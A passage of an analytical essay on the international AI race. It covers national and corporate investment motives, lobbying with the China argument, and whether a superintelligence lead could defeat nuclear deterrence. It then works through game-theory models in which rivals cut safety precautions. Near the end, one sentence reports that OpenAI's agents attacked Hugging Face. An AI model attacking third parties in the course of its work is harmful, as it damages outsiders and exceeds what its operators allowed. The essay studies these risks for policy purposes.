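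There is less evidence that China is racing towards AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the "AI Plus" plan mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and that the new Five-Year Plan only says that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, which a serious state project would probably require. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have spoken of pursuing AGI, but their companies have far less money for it than their American rivals. Zhipu raised about $2 billion through its funding rounds and stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

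Williams (2025) sees more urgency, and writes that Xi Jinping is mobilising the Communist Party and the country to outpace the United States in AI, while cities and companies work out how to carry out his orders. This does not necessarily contradict Transformer, because Xi may want Chinese companies to lead in chips, robots and industrial software without planning to build a superintelligence. Public plans are weak evidence about secret ones, though a large diversion of chips to a state project would be hard to hide.

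China could still start reacting more strongly. The Trump administration opened its 2025 action plan by saying that the United States is racing for "global dominance" in AI. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai that summer complained that this line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the United States is racing.

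### Companies that fear spending too little

The strongest reactions to rivals may be between American companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a passage saying that the actual race to AGI is mostly among companies based in the United States. In July 2024, six months before R1 appeared, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater for his company than the risk of overinvesting.

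Such a company might build even if it doubts that the demand will come. Suppose an unneeded data centre would cost it $10 billion, but being without one in a boom would cost it $50 billion in lost business. Building is then the better bet if the chance of a boom is above one in six. If a competitor also builds, customers have somewhere else to go, so the company would lose more business by not building and will build even when a boom is less likely. Richardson's reaction term thus applies to Microsoft and Google as it does to the two countries.

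Demand for AI services is another reason to build, and it would exist without any rivalry. In October 2026, Microsoft was still reporting more demand than it could supply. Some of this demand comes from AI developers that rent computing power with their investors' money, and it would shrink if those investors lost confidence.

### Europe's fear of dependence

European governments worry about depending on the United States and China. A foreign supplier, or its government, could raise prices, restrict access or cut off a service that hospitals and ministries need every day. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment…* (Bego, 2026), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, describes how this fear has led many countries to seek "sovereign AI", meaning AI and infrastructure under their own control. Some are willing to pay more, or accept less mature products, to get it.

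An ally can cause this fear as easily as an enemy can. American companies supply much of Europe's cloud computing, and their growing closeness to the American government and armed forces adds to the fear. In Richardson's model, much of Europe's motive for spending belongs in the constant g, because Europe would want its own suppliers even if American spending stopped rising.

Europe probably cannot become completely independent in AI. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), an analysis produced in cooperation with Austria's defence ministry, argues that no state apart from the United States and China can secure every layer of AI production, however much it spends, because one or two suppliers dominate each of several layers. Späth recommends that other countries choose and diversify their dependencies. They can also use open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that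 anyone with enough compute can run them. Such models have repeatedly come close to the best closed models within months. If this continues, Europe can have good AI without matching American budgets. The gigafactories would then be useful mainly as insurance, though they will still need American chips.

Europe's military spending on AI is also a response to Russia. Bego identifies the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 as a major reason for the renewed interest in defence technology. By some estimates, defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion of venture capital between January and October 2025, more than twice the total for 2024. Better relations between the United States and China would do little to change what Poland or Finland wants to buy.

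Domestic politics also affects how much each power spends and through whom. *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* (Bradford, Li and Waxman, 2025) argues that American, Chinese and European technology strategies depend on each power's constitution and legal institutions as well as on outside threats. The repeated delays to the gigafactories fit this view, since they came largely from European budget procedures.

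### Lobbying with the China argument

Companies have reasons to encourage the fear of China. In *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim trace how the technology industry has used the idea of a race to promote policies it favors. One of the four wrote the Transformer article, which draws largely on this research.

For almost a decade, American technology companies and investors have cited competition with China when seeking government money or opposing regulation. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. The following year, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave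 American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024, a campaign website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a Californian bill on safety testing would let China take the lead. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its action plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

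Politicians have adopted the argument too. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. It finds that industry witnesses linked freedom from regulation with American values, and that several senators then made the same link. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China at a hearing in May 2025. At the same hearing, Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

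Companies also use the China argument to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China cannot build powerful AI first. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, persuaded Trump to allow sales of its H20 chip to China again by arguing that the United States is better off if China depends on American chips, according to Phenomenal World (2025). Each position suits the company's business, but that does not make it false or insincere, and Transformer acknowledges that some advocates believe what they say. Transformer discloses that its own main funder also supported two of the think tanks that it says helped shape the Biden administration's chip policy.

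It is hard to show that this lobbying raised total investment. The Pentagon's request for AI funding grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, which is still far less than the companies' own budgets. Lobbying probably matters more where it makes building cheaper, through tax relief, faster permits and fewer rules. In Richardson's model, this would lower *a*, the restraining effect of cost. With *g* = 10 and *k* = 0.5, reducing *a* from 1 to 0.8 in both countries raises each country's spending from 20 to 33, even though neither fears the other more.

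### If the rivalry eased

Better relations between the United States and China would do little to change the largest source of AI spending, because Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would still compete for customers and fear having too little computing capacity. Europe would also still have reasons to spend, since it would still depend on American cloud companies and have Russia as a neighbour.

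If the United States lifted its controls on chip exports, Chinese spending could rise or fall. Alibaba and Tencent could buy more of the best chips, and might well spend more as a result. Beijing would have less reason to hurry its chip programme, although a later American president could bring the controls back.

Government support for the AI industry would probably shrink if the rivalry ended. Bego suggests that the rivalry could keep AI spending high for longer, because governments would feel pressure to prop up the market if investors pulled out. Without it, a rescue would be harder to justify to taxpayers. American companies would also lose one of their most effective arguments against regulation, so the government might find it easier to slow them down, even if they still wanted to spend as much.

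## What the first to arrive would gain

Much of the fear in the AI race comes from the belief that the first power to build superintelligence could stop its rivals from ever catching up. With most other technologies, such as railways or mobile phones, a country that comes second can buy or copy what the leader has.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as a level of technological and other advantages that would allow "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses a slightly milder definition, under which the holder can get the outcomes it wants in every area of power and keep doing so indefinitely.

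In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays urging the United States to compete fiercely to stay ahead. Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI.

### From a small lead to dominance

The argument starts with AI that can do AI research. A company could run many copies of it day and night, and they would improve the company's algorithms, training methods and perhaps chips. Each generation would be better than the last at building the next, a feedback loop that researchers call an intelligence explosion.

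The first company to automate its AI research would pull away from competitors that still relied on human researchers. Its government could then use the AI to find an enemy's missile submarines, disable the enemy's command systems, design new weapons or make its own economy grow many times faster. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point quotes a report that likens a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

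The idea that AI will speed up AI research has some support. Rendall and colleagues see early signs of this in how much coding agents now contribute to building AI. They also cite the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which more than half gave at least a 50% chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

However, research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Progress accelerates by itself only if each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires. If it adds less, the gains shrink and progress slows. Human and AI researchers also need chips for their experiments, and even cleverer ones would have to wait for large experiments to finish. Nobody yet knows whether AI's contribution to research will outweigh these limits.

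Even if progress did accelerate, the leader would not necessarily get further ahead in time. Suppose one developer follows the same path as another, always four months behind. If capability, by some measure, doubles every year, the leader is about 1.26 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 16 times as capable. But the follower still reaches each level four months after the leader, unless the leader uses those months to stop it or the follower runs short of chips. To gain a decisive advantage, the leader would therefore have to turn better AI into real power quickly, or lengthen its lead by attracting more money and talent and keeping its discoveries secret.

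### How far behind the followers are

In his April 2026 testimony, Chan put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind the best American ones, a gap that chip export controls contribute to. More precise estimates usually compare open-weight models with closed ones, which only their developers can run. These estimates are a rough guide to the gap between the two countries, since many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American. They would leave out a Chinese model that its developer kept private.

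In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It compared them using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of general ability. The average gap on the index was 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

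The gap appears wider in cybersecurity, which matters more to armed forces. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer systems. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October for GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. AISI and Epoch use different tests, so the October figure does not show that the gap widened again after July. The Decoder reported that AISI and its American counterpart found Kimi K3, another Chinese model, far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks.

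Leads measured in months make it unlikely that one country has already pulled away. But these estimates cover only models that outsiders can test, and an American company may be using a better one internally. Followers also learn from the leader through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. American companies have accused several Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. Chan thinks distillation explains only part of China's progress, because Chinese researchers have also made real advances of their own. Still, if a company kept a powerful new model to itself, rivals could not learn from the model's answers and the gap might grow.

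Rivals could try to steal the leader's model. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser who wrote a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), cites RAND research that found that frontier AI companies were years away from reliably stopping skilled state hackers. A thief would still need enough computing power to run the model.

### Could superintelligence defeat nuclear weapons?

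In the same volume, James Fearon argues that no lead in AI is likely to let one nuclear power conquer another. Nuclear weapons changed war because a country can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To escape that threat, the owner of an AGI would need to destroy all the enemy's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or stop every weapon that survived.

A surprise attack would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at nearly the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation in real conditions. The defender could make it harder by adding decoys. A footnote in Fearon's chapter suggests that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Cyberattacks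 could disable the systems that control the weapons, but a threatened country could disconnect those systems from outside networks, and any damage would probably be temporary.

A perfect missile shield would be even harder to build. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and even a superintelligence could not foresee a choice a general made by tossing a coin in private. A country that no longer trusted its missiles could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs.

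Fearon argues that economic growth would not solve the problem either. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake. China could therefore resist American threats to its vital interests even if only the United States had AGI.

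Fearon allows for some exceptions. AI that could control people's minds would defeat his argument, though he considers this fanciful. Better targeting and cyberattacks could also help one side take territory that the other would not risk nuclear war to defend, and he discusses a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where timing could matter. His argument applies only to countries that have nuclear weapons or a reliable nuclear ally, and France is the only EU member with its own nuclear weapons.

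A more basic objection is that people cannot guess what a superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues cite the comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. This objection makes Fearon's conclusion less certain, but it is also a poor argument for racing, because it means nobody can be confident that superintelligence would deliver victory to its owner. Fearon adds that if its powers were unlimited, stopping everyone from building it would make more sense than racing for it, since people could not safely trust even their own government with it.

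*Demonstrating Restraint* likewise concludes that the leader would need to meet several demanding technical conditions to escape unacceptable retaliation. A decisive advantage over another nuclear power therefore looks unlikely, at least without AI far beyond today's.

### Inventing a technology and using it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes the economic part of the argument. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he finds that countries gained most from technologies with uses throughout the economy, such as machine tools and computers, by spreading them across many industries. This took decades and depended on training many ordinary engineers. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States gained more industrial power by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts. In the late twentieth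 century, Japan led in consumer electronics and some chips, while the United States made better use of computers across its economy.

If AI follows this pattern, the first country to build AGI could still lose the economic contest to one that put slightly weaker models into more factories and hospitals. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of RAND count at least five separate races with China, including races to bring AI into the economy and to shape the technology that other countries use. The writer Dan Wang, whom the Lowy Institute quotes, rejects the idea of a clear finish and suggests that the United States build more power plants and revive its manufacturing.

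Ding's historical cases may be a poor guide to superintelligence. Machine tools spread slowly partly because people had to learn to use them, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could do the work itself and help redesign the factory. It would still need electricity, machines and the factory owner's permission. Ding's argument is therefore strongest for AI like today's and weakens as AI needs less human help.

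### Whether the powers want the same prize

Chan testified that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology, as the "AI Plus" campaign sets out, and do not aim to achieve AGI. The armed forces and security agencies want AI too. He describes Chinese companies as running several races of their own, to make models cheaper, get them used more widely and put AI in physical machines. Downloads of Chinese models on Hugging Face have overtaken those of American ones, and Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chan accepts that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if only computing power and the race to AGI mattered.

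In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an article for Foreign Affairs, Kahl expects the United States and China to lead in different parts of AI. He writes that American companies control about seven times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones and still make the most capable models, but that the best Chinese models are nearly as good at everyday tasks such as summarising documents or writing routine code. Chinese companies could therefore lead in selling cheaper AI abroad and in putting it into machines and factories, while American companies lead in the most advanced services. Kahl calls this "asymmetric" bipolarity, with no clear winner.

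However, in September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, cited the roadmap and Alibaba's planned investment of more than $53 billion to argue that a US-only moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. That sum is Alibaba's existing three-year budget for AI and cloud computing, most of which would make sense without superintelligence. The roadmap shows that a major Chinese company wants to build superintelligence, or at least wants investors to think so, but not that the Chinese government has adopted the same goal.

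Späth thinks that the United States and China are in a race that the first to finish will win, because the best models, computing power and talent will help decide which of them dominates the world. He argues that good enough AI will do for everyone else, including the European Union.

The American government has not consistently acted as if a decisive prize were close either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China under certain conditions, and that neither country has imposed the kind of secrecy seen in the nuclear arms race. But several American companies openly aim to build AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks.

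### Three ways to lose by racing

Even if arriving first would bring an advantage, a country that tries to gain it runs the three risks that Rendall and colleagues identify: being overtaken, war and loss of control.

At most one country can win, and it won't necessarily be the United States, especially if American talk of a race prompts China to join it. Espionage could also help China advance faster by giving it the results of expensive American research.

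War becomes more likely if a government expects to be at the mercy of the country that wins the race. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. Countries have started preventive wars over smaller fears. Fearon's case for nuclear deterrence should reassure China's leaders if they believe it, but they might not want to stake their survival on his forecast.

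Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that either side would attack to stop a rival's AI project. Superintelligence remains theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction, and few would risk nuclear war over research that looks harmless. The researchers worry more about a crisis that has already begun, when a country might not know that a cyberattack had disabled some of its weapons, and both sides could therefore expect to win. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is the most obvious place for such a crisis.

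A country that won the race but lost control of its AI would lose the benefits of winning. Aschenbrenner recognised this danger and used it as a reason to race. He argued that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it by slowing down at the critical moment to make its AI safe, and could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan depends on several doubtful assumptions. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a war, and then either accept American terms or be weak enough for the United States to disarm it without unacceptable losses. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, China would not be that weak. The American government would also have to use its lead to work on safety, although the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence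 would follow human intentions. An American monopoly could even help someone establish a dictatorship in the United States.

The lead would also have to be long enough for the leader to make a superintelligence safe. If the estimates from Epoch AI and AISI are a fair guide, the United States could slow down for roughly four to seven months before China caught up. Nobody knows whether that would be enough, and a government that feared losing its lead would be reluctant to slow down for that long.

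## How racing makes rivals take more risk

A government that fears losing its lead may skip safety work it would otherwise have done, and its rival may reason the same way. Several researchers have built mathematical models of this problem. The models leave out most of what real governments do, but they show which conditions can lead rational rivals into a danger neither wants.

### A race between two teams

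*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams, which could be companies or countries, to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, based on its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, there would be a 30% chance of a disaster that ruins everyone.

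Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. It is 0 for a team that does not mind who wins, and 1 for a team that considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. It also measures the winner's advantage, which is how much better it is to come first than second if no disaster happens.

Suppose there are two teams, each of which knows the other's capability, and let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of just under s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

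(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. This is the result that Armstrong and colleagues give, and Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, state the same formula.

If the lead is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the follower could get a payoff of almost 0.3 by winning, more than the 0.25 it would get by staying behind. If e is only 0.25, the leader can raise its safety to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

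Both teams would do better by taking every precaution than by accepting the 60% risk. The leader would still win, and the payoffs would rise from 0.4 to 1 for the leader and from 0.2 to 0.5 for the follower. But the follower could then win by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, which would raise its payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.8. The leader anticipates this and cuts its safety to prevent it. The result is an equilibrium, in which neither team gains by changing its choice alone, although both would gain by changing together.

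The model measures the lead and the safety level on the same scale, where a lead of 1 gives enough time for every precaution. If complete safety took 20 months of extra work, a lead of four months would count as 0.2. Nobody knows how long complete safety would take, so the model can't show whether an American lead of four to seven months is large or small. It does show that Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a lead to improve safety would work better if the follower had less to fear from losing.

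### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk of disaster when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. If μ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners, and the race is safer. With n teams, the average gap between the two most capable is μ/(n + 1), so more teams usually means a closer race. If μ and e are both 1 and everyone's capability is public, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Halving e lowers the two-team figure to 42%. These percentages depend on the chosen numbers and are not forecasts.

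A third team adds no danger in this version if it is far behind, because the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up. The European Union would therefore add to the danger only if it came close to the front. If teams know only their own capability, more teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

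Knowing more about the race can make it more dangerous. With two teams, enmity (e) of 1 and an importance of capability (μ) of 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both know everything. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety when it is weak, so a disaster is likely only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will also cut corners if their capabilities are close. However, Armstrong and colleagues find that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability counts for little.

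Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that this warning about information applies only to some races. In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins. They add luck, so that a team's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

where d is how far its score exceeds its rival's and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A score advantage of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the results become those of Armstrong and colleagues.

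If luck matters a lot, cutting corners does little to improve a team's chances, so both teams take more care. Public information then reduces risk overall, because a team that knows it is far behind has little reason to gamble. In a simulation with high enmity (0.9), public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when m, the decisiveness of the race, was above about 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive early in research and more decisive near the end. If they are right, openness about AI progress would reduce the risk at first and increase it later, but nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is.

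Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with past races. One example is the mistaken American fear of a Soviet lead in missiles. Soviet leaders had encouraged this fear by exaggerating their production, apparently hoping that the United States would give up. Because the true numbers were secret, the United States built more missiles instead, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme and set off no race. These cases show that the mechanism is plausible, but they also differ in many other ways. The Manhattan Project fits the model less well. Fear of a German bomb drove it at first, but they mention Daniel Ellsberg's observation that it continued to take unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

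Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, which is doubtful for AI because a team that is behind could also lose control of its models. When Emery-Xu and colleagues drop this assumption, the race becomes more dangerous. Each team takes fewer precautions because they protect it only partly when its rivals can also cause a disaster.

A larger lead may not always make a race safer. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe earlier work in which a wider gap reduces the risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. A state that expects defeat to be unbearable may take extreme risks to avoid it.

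### A disaster that drops out of the calculation

Investors normally delay a large, irreversible project if its outcome is uncertain, because they may learn something that saves them from a costly mistake. The more they could lose, the more reason they have to wait. They have less reason to wait if a rival might get there first. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even the risk of a terrible disaster does not restore the reason to wait if the disaster would strike both sides whoever causes it.

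In Tan's model, two countries can deploy an AGI worth V, at a cost of I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and otherwise both countries lose D. The country that comes second gets a share S of the value. The expected payoffs are:

Deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect which is better. Going first is better than coming second whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π). But the first country expects to gain overall only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". When V is in this range, a country deploys AGI even though it expects a loss, because it expects to lose more if its rival goes first.

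Suppose V is 50, I is 10, π is 0.8 and the second country gets nothing. The suicide region then runs from 12.5 to 62.5 if D is 200, and from 12.5 to 112.5 if D is 400.

| Outcome for a country | Payoff if D = 200 | Payoff if D = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| It deploys first | −10 | −50 |
| Its rival deploys first | −40 | −80 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the damage from a disaster makes both kinds of deployment worse, but going first is still better by 30. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that holds back can expect peace to continue, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason not to strike.

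Tan's comparison leaves out the last row of the table. A country that trusted its rival to wait would wait too, since waiting would give it 0 and deploying −10. The result therefore holds only if each country believes the other will deploy anyway. Tan states this assumption and applies the model only to a race that is already under way. In other models, such as the one in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, self-interest can lead countries to hold back.

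The disaster also cancels out only if both countries are equally likely to cause it. Suppose a government thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. With a D of 200, it would rather go first even if the AGI were worth nothing, because it expects to lose 50 by going first and 60 if its rival does. Greater fear of a disaster therefore makes it want to hurry more. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and sees the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI. If both sides think they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong. By the same arithmetic, a government that considered its rival more careful would be more willing to let it go first.

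An accident that shows AI to be harder to control could cause some delay, even in Tan's model. The probability of a disaster still affects the decision to deploy, though its size does not, because the winner gets the prize only if the AGI is safe. In the example, if an accident convinced both sides that π was 0.5 rather than 0.8, the value at which they start to deploy would rise from 12.5 to 20. Tan therefore goes too far in concluding that a "warning shot" (a limited AI disaster) would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

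The model also compares payoffs at only one moment, when safety research has reached the same point for both countries, and Tan leaves calculating the value of waiting to future work. Tan places the current race between the United States and China inside the suicide region as an illustration, without estimating V, D or π from data.

### Sharing the prize

In both models, a race is safer if the loser gets more. In the example with a D of 200, the suicide region disappears once the second country receives about 44% of the value. Bova and colleagues add a "windfall clause" to Armstrong's model, under which the winner gives part of its profits to good causes. If it gave away half, and every team valued those causes as much as its own profits, the effective enmity would halve, which would raise the leader's safety in the earlier example from 0.4 to 0.8. Companies might sign such a clause, and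 courts might enforce it, but nobody could easily force a country with a decisive advantage to pay.

Tan also proposes that anyone deploying AGI should first put down a deposit, which they would lose if they had no independent safety certificate. The ideal deposit would be twice what the disaster would cost each country, and Tan accepts that no company or government could afford it. A smaller deposit would still discourage haste, but there is no authority to collect it from states.

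### When regulation helps

The players in these models calculate their best choice exactly. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses an evolutionary model, in which developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most. Unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones, but a developer who never takes precautions loses everything with probability p.

Suppose the prize is large and close, and two unsafe developers reach it s times as fast as two safe ones but lose it with probability p. The group then does better with safe development if p is above 1 − 1/s. But because an unsafe developer also beats any safe one it meets, safe behaviour spreads by itself only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, these limits are 33% and 78%, and between them safe development is better for the group but does not spread by itself.

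Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only when the risk of an accident from skipping safety is between 33% and 78%. In that range, everyone would be better off with safe development, but reckless behaviour spreads. Above 78%, developers become careful without regulation. Below 33%, they gain more from speed than they lose through accidents, so safety rules would leave them worse off. If the prize is far away, steady income matters more than winning, and in the model it sometimes makes sense to encourage risk.

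The argument against regulation at low risk depends on counting only the developers' gains and losses. The limits stay the same if the developers share the damage among themselves, but the argument ignores harm to people outside the race. A 30% chance of disaster may be a good bet for two companies that can lose only their investment, but it would be a terrible one for the public if the disaster could kill people.

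*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models developers in a network where each competes only with its neighbours. If a few developers have far more connections than the rest, unsafe behaviour becomes less common and regulation less necessary. Regulators might then change the whole industry by influencing a few central companies. The simulations involve at least a hundred players, so this finding is weak evidence about a contest among three powers.

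### How people play the game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a similar game on people. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice paid more immediately and moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1, but it raised the chance that a player who won or tied would lose everything. For a player who always chose unsafe development, this chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

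The data did not support the researchers' main predictions, which they had registered in advance. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90% were not significantly more careful than those facing 60%, and participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the best predictor of a participant's choice was the opponent's last move. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Those who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but this link was weaker, and its statistical significance depended on which other variables the analysis included.

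This is some evidence that, as the race models assume, people respond more to a rival than to the size of the danger. But the participants were individuals playing a short game. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment did not test how people behave when a disaster would strike both sides.

AI models are no substitute for human players here. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same game and found no common strategy. Models that recalled the rules well could still be poor at tracking the game or calculating payoffs.

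### Which assumptions fit governments

Most of these models assume that winning is worth far more than coming second. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticizes the wider literature for the same assumption and gives joint safety testing by several companies as an example of cooperation that such models overlook. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers, and Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons gives another reason for doubt. If they are right, e is lower for the United States and China than in the most alarming examples. However, leaders who expect total defeat will cut corners on safety even if they are wrong. Tan's result is less sensitive to the gap between first and second place. If the second country in the example got a quarter of the value, the suicide region would still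 run from 25 to about 83.

The models also assume that safety precautions always slow development. Testing takes time, but accidents also cause delays. OpenAI reported significant delays to its research after its agents attacked Hugging Face. A developer that skips precautions may therefore end up slower, so even a country that cares only about winning has a reason to take precautions that prevent such setbacks.

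Another doubtful assumption is that both sides agree on how dangerous the technology is. Even experts disagree widely about this. A government that accepts the lowest estimates thinks there is hardly any danger. It is not knowingly taking a risk out of fear of its rival, so a promise of restraint from the other side would not make it more careful.

Finally, Armstrong's teams each make one choice, and Tan's countries make one decision to deploy. They cannot negotiate, respond to each other's behavior, or make verifiable agreements. Governments can do all of these things over many years, so each has more chances to learn whether the other would hold back.

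## When self-interest favours slowing down

The countries Tan describes deploy a dangerous AGI because each expects the other to deploy anyway. A country that was confident its rival would wait might do better by waiting too, even if it cared only about its own survival and power. Whether it would do better depends on how it ranks four outcomes: both race, both wait, only it races, or only its rival races.

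### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Each can catch a rabbit alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases rabbits goes hungry.

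In the RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show how the same race can be either game. In their model, two countries each choose careful or accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the added danger. If only one accelerates, the careful country has a chance x, less than half, of building AGI first.

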